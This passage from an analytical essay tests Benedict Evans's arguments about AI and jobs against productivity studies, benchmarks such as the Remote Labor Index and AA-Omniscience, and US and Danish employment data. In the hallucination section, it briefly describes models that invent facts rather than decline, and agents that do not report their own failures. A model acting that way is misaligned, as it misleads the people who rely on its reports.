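The Jevons paradox is about how much work customers want, while Autor and Thompson also ask who can do it. Inventory clerks look like a success for P3. The growth of online retail surely helped, and Evans has a slide on how automated stock control let supermarkets carry five times as many products. But clerks whose pay fell might not consider this a success.

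### Is it a task or a job?

In 2023 Evans wrote as if automation always left a person in place to do ten times the work. His 2026 talks include the counterexample of the elevator attendant. Otis introduced an automatic elevator in 1950, and a button replaced the attendant's entire job. Accountants, by contrast, provided more than calculation, and Evans listed "experience, authenticity, judgement" among the things their clients were paying for. So he now distinguishes tasks, which machines can take over, from jobs, which usually change and survive.

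Bessen's findings give some support to "usually". Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. This test is lenient, though, because it doesn't count telegraph operators, whose customers moved to other technologies, or any occupation that shrank by 90% but still existed in 2010.

The distinction between tasks and jobs is easy to draw in hindsight, but it is less clear that anyone could have used it beforehand. In 1945 a department store might have said that its attendants greeted customers, reassured nervous ones and knew where everything was, all of which sounds like a job. In 2013, according to Silicon Continent, the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that accountants would be automated at 94%, because so much of accounting looks like tasks. Evans left the case of Philippine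 outsourcing open. As he uses it, the distinction helps workers think about their own work, but it doesn't yet produce forecasts.

Garicano asks how hard it would be to separate the task a machine can do from the rest of the job. It is hard when nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need, when doing one task makes a worker better at another, or when someone has to take responsibility for the combined result. An accountant who signs an audit meets the last condition. An elevator attendant met none of them very well, since passengers nearly always just wanted to be taken to a floor. We could have checked these conditions in 1945, without hindsight, which is a real improvement. But whether a job meets them can change with the technology. Garicano describes a Chinese customer-service firm that keeps human agents partly because switching between the AI and a person in mid-call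 costs too much. That reason would disappear if the AI learned to handle the delicate moments itself.

Even a job that survives may employ far fewer people. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. This is the case where a = 0.1, and everyone keeps working full time only if output rises tenfold. Gans adds that demand can also grow because the service improves, which the formula leaves out. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents can give more attention to strategy, and clients may buy more because the service is better as well as cheaper. But a forecaster who distinguishes tasks from jobs still needs to know the elasticity of demand. Gans lists it among six questions that a forecaster must answer, alongside which tasks are exposed and what expertise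 remains.

### Software as a current test

Programming is the most advanced use of generative AI, so the paradox should appear there early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how many commits, or saved batches of changes, the two made.

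Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised them by 140%, and agents that work alone by 180%. The gains were much smaller later in the process, where developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions). Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone because they cannot publish software themselves.

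Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that people still carry out, such as reviewing code and preparing it for launch. In the formula, a is therefore much closer to one for releases than for coding alone. A developer who publishes 30% more needs 23% less labour per release, rather than 90% less. If labour were the only cost, an elasticity of 0.5 would then leave 88% of the jobs and an elasticity of 1.5 would give 114%. Until AI speeds up the later steps, the effect on the number of jobs should be small in either direction.

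The evidence about demand is less encouraging for Evans. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some marketplaces, but downloads and ratings in the apps' first three months have not risen to match. People may already have about as many apps as they want, the new apps may be bad, or users may need more time to find them. The economists cannot distinguish between these explanations. Many apps were also already free, so cheaper coding could not lower their price.

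The study also leaves out the software that companies buy or write for their own use, where Evans expects much of the new demand. Eastwood reports that Demirer advises those companies to make teams smaller. They could then retrain some developers for the later steps, or keep them all coding in more teams. The second option makes sense only if the company has a use for the extra software.

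## Errors, speed of adoption and the job figures since 2023

P1 to P3 depend on history and economics, which have changed little since 2023, but P4 and P5 can go out of date because they depend on what AI can do and how companies behave. Evans used P4 to place LLMs in the same class as typewriters and spreadsheets, and P5 to argue that workers would have time to adjust.

### Why errors keep a person at work

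Evans disliked the word "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that an LLM presents as fact. He thought people misunderstood what happens when they type a question. The LLM, he wrote, produces the sort of answer people would probably give to similar questions, rather than looking anything up. When Evans asked ChatGPT for his own biography more than once, it gave conflicting answers that were all plausible for somebody like him. It variously said that he had gone to Cambridge, Oxford or the LSE and that his first job was in equity research, consulting or financial journalism, but never that he had gone to MIT and then into catering management.

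Evans infers from this that firms will still need people. A likely answer is often true, but a false one can fit the pattern just as well, so the reader can't tell whether an answer is true just by looking at it. A person has to check any answer that someone relies on.

Software can do some of the checking, as Evans accepted in his 2026 slide about scalable verification. A bigger problem for P4 is that the work can still need a person without needing as many people as before. If a report takes ten hours to write and one hour to check, one employee can check what ten used to write. P4 then implies only that the office will still need someone, and how many people it needs depends on demand, as in P3.

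People make errors too. A law partner reads a trainee's draft closely and another partner's much less closely, so the firm cares how the machine compares with the person it would otherwise have trusted. Evans called LLMs "infinite interns", but firms already have to check human interns' work. If both need checking and the machine is cheaper, P4 is a reason to expect the checker to keep their job, but little reason to expect the intern to keep theirs.

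### Finished projects and wrong guesses

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a whole piece of paid work. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each includes a brief, the files needed and a professional's finished work, which took 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and three people compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

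The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Many failures were crude. About 18% of the AI's submissions had corrupt files and 36% were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

We can use the index for a rough estimate of how much human labour the remaining errors protect. The evaluators needed 11.4 minutes, or 0.19 hours, to judge an average submission. Suppose a client gives every project to the agent, spends that long checking the result and hires a freelancer to start again whenever the agent has failed. If r is the automation rate, the average project then takes

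0.19 + (1 − r) × 28.9 hours

of human work. At 2.5% this is 28.4 hours, a saving of 2%. At 41.3% it is 17.2 hours, a saving of about 41%, and clients would have to order nearly 70% more projects to keep the same freelancers busy. The real saving could be smaller, because the evaluators had a professional's version to compare with and the agent probably fails more often on long projects. It could also be larger, because a freelancer might repair the AI's attempt instead of starting again. Either way, checking takes very little of the time. Nearly all the remaining work consists of redoing what the agent got wrong, and that shrinks as the agent improves.

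The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, so even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do every remote job. But Mazeika and colleagues think AI is fundamentally different from earlier automation. People whose job was doing sums could retrain for work that electronic calculators couldn't do, whereas AI companies are trying to automate intelligence itself. They argue that a system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills close to ours and could take on new jobs as they arose.

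This is close to Susskind's objection to P2, but here we can measure progress towards the condition. Claude Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects, and the excluded work may be harder to automate. The argument also concerns a system that Evans would call AGI, which he treated as an exception. Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes it harder to treat everything short of AGI as ordinary automation.

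An agent that fails on a project may not report that it has failed. *AA-Omniscience*, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built at the firm Artificial Analysis, measures something close to Evans's experiment with his biography: whether a model that doesn't know a fact will invent one. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models can't search the web, and their instructions say that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The result is

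hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's responses are wrong. In November 2025, for example, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of its responses were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong.

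In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates for leading models from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Evans's 2023 description no longer fits every model, since a model with a rate of 4% nearly always declines to answer or gives a partly correct answer when it doesn't give a correct one. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models on sale, so greater ability has not reliably removed the problem.

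P4 therefore still holds as a claim about responsibility. LLMs still make errors that readers can't see, and a firm that will be sued over a mistake has good reason to have somebody check. Evans's stronger claim, that a person uses the machine to do ten times the work, no longer fits every case. On about four in ten of the freelance projects, the client doesn't need the freelancer, only somebody to look at the result for a few minutes.

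### From a chatbot to a changed company

Evans granted that ChatGPT had spread much faster than earlier technology. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977, but the number of PCs in use did not reach 100 million until the early 1990s. ChatGPT's users did not need a new device or network, because for them it was just a website.

Evans argued that companies would be slower to adopt AI. Large firms used almost 500 software applications each, yet cloud services handled barely a quarter of their workflows. A law firm can't do much with a raw translation service, because it also needs security, version control and protection for client privilege. It therefore waits for a legal software company to build a product. Many large companies then take 18 months to decide on a purchase, about as long as a startup's funding lasts.

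A single general-purpose prompt box would remove much of this delay, but Evans doubted it could replace those applications, because different jobs need different tools. He expected LLMs to move from empty boxes towards buttons and menus, and thought that even simple products built on a single model would take time to make.

By 2026 the case for the prompt box had become stronger, because an employee could ask an AI to write the missing software. In his September essay, Evans answers that writing the code was rarely the hardest part. Most people are not tool-builders. A very good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients, and may never notice that software could do one of her routine tasks. Somebody who does notice still has to get everyone else to change. No single employee can impose a new way of paying suppliers, for example, when it might affect 500 people in five departments,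 with three systems of record and four sets of regulations.

He also distinguishes improvised from institutionalised work. A small firm that hires five graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, while PwC, which hires three or four thousand, uses dedicated software. AI makes improvising much easier, but once many people depend on a process and it involves revenue and risk, the company needs security, audits and somebody accountable for it.

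This is a convincing account of why company-wide processes change slowly. It applies less well to work that one person does alone, since a marketing assistant can draft an advertisement with a chatbot without asking five departments. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful. By 2024, 41% were using chatbots even where the employer had done nothing to promote them. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied the tools and offered training, the figure was 93%. In the United States, use among all workers was approaching 50%, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

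The Danish data mostly support Evans's distinction between using a tool and changing a company. Nearly one user in five saved more than an hour on the days they used a chatbot, and 85% of users spent the saved time on other parts of their job. The survey also gives P4 some support, because about 35% of the new tasks that chatbots had created involved reviewing AI output or checking that it complied with rules, such as checking legal accuracy.

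The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends a view like P5 with a more general theory, which he and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as Normal Technology". It draws on research into how inventions such as electricity became useful products and then spread. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. He warned that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI will soon take all our jobs. The warning applies to the freelance estimate above, which assumes that clients will use whatever works.

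Narayanan thinks AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, whereas Evans compares it to the internet. Narayanan also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. He makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, as Evans does for AGI. These exceptions leave the most worrying case largely outside the theory.

Slow adoption also only delays the effect on jobs. If a company takes five years to reorganise its claims department, the dismissals may come five years later, after some of the staff have retired or found other work. That makes the transition less painful, as Evans says, but the department may end up just as small. The delay also ends eventually, and by December 2026 a company that began an 18-month decision when Evans published his essay has had time to complete two.

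### The job figures

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They sort occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work an LLM could do, then compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

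There was no widespread loss of jobs in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

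Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. This resembles what Autor and colleagues found about automation and augmentation since 1940. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be learned from textbooks more easily than knowledge that comes from experience, and that textbook knowledge is much of what a new graduate has to offer. If so, the AI that Evans compares to interns may be competing with actual interns for work.

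The economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they leave out technology firms and allow for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The sample contains few very small firms and no firms that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in their summary of the new results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The 19% figure therefore describes these firms reasonably well, but it is uncertain whether it holds for the whole country.

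Humlum and Vestergaard found no such effect in their Danish study. They linked their survey to official records of earnings and hours, and compared how these changed for workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This also held for workplaces that had adopted chatbots. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for heavy users and early-career jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found that some users moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

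These results count against the idea that a firm which adopts chatbots soon needs fewer young workers, but they don't rule out a wider effect. If AI reduced demand for everybody in an occupation, users and non-users would both lose, and comparing them would not reveal the loss. The records also stop in December 2024, when the AI available was much weaker than the agents of 2026. The American data run 18 months longer, but they measure how exposed an occupation is, not whether a particular employer uses AI.

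In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the partners of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI.

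Most of the 1.5 million are jobs that would exist only if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million. A different starting year or definition could change the gap a great deal. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, uses official payroll data for office-based industries and finds a gap twice as large.

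The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, at least for the start of the decline. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If companies take years to adopt new technology, as Evans argues, AI can't have caused the first losses. Levanon replies that a temporary shock should fade, but the gap is still widening and output in these industries has kept growing. That is a reason to suspect AI has contributed more recently, though firms can also produce more with fewer people for other reasons.

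The figures give a net gain of about 3.7 million American jobs since April 2023, which is consistent with Evans's claim about total employment. They don't show that cheaper office work paid for the new jobs, as P2 would require. The shortage of entry-level posts is also a problem for P4. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Evans expects firms to keep experienced people to check what the machines produce, but many of those people learned to spot errors by doing the junior work that firms are now hiring fewer beginners to do.
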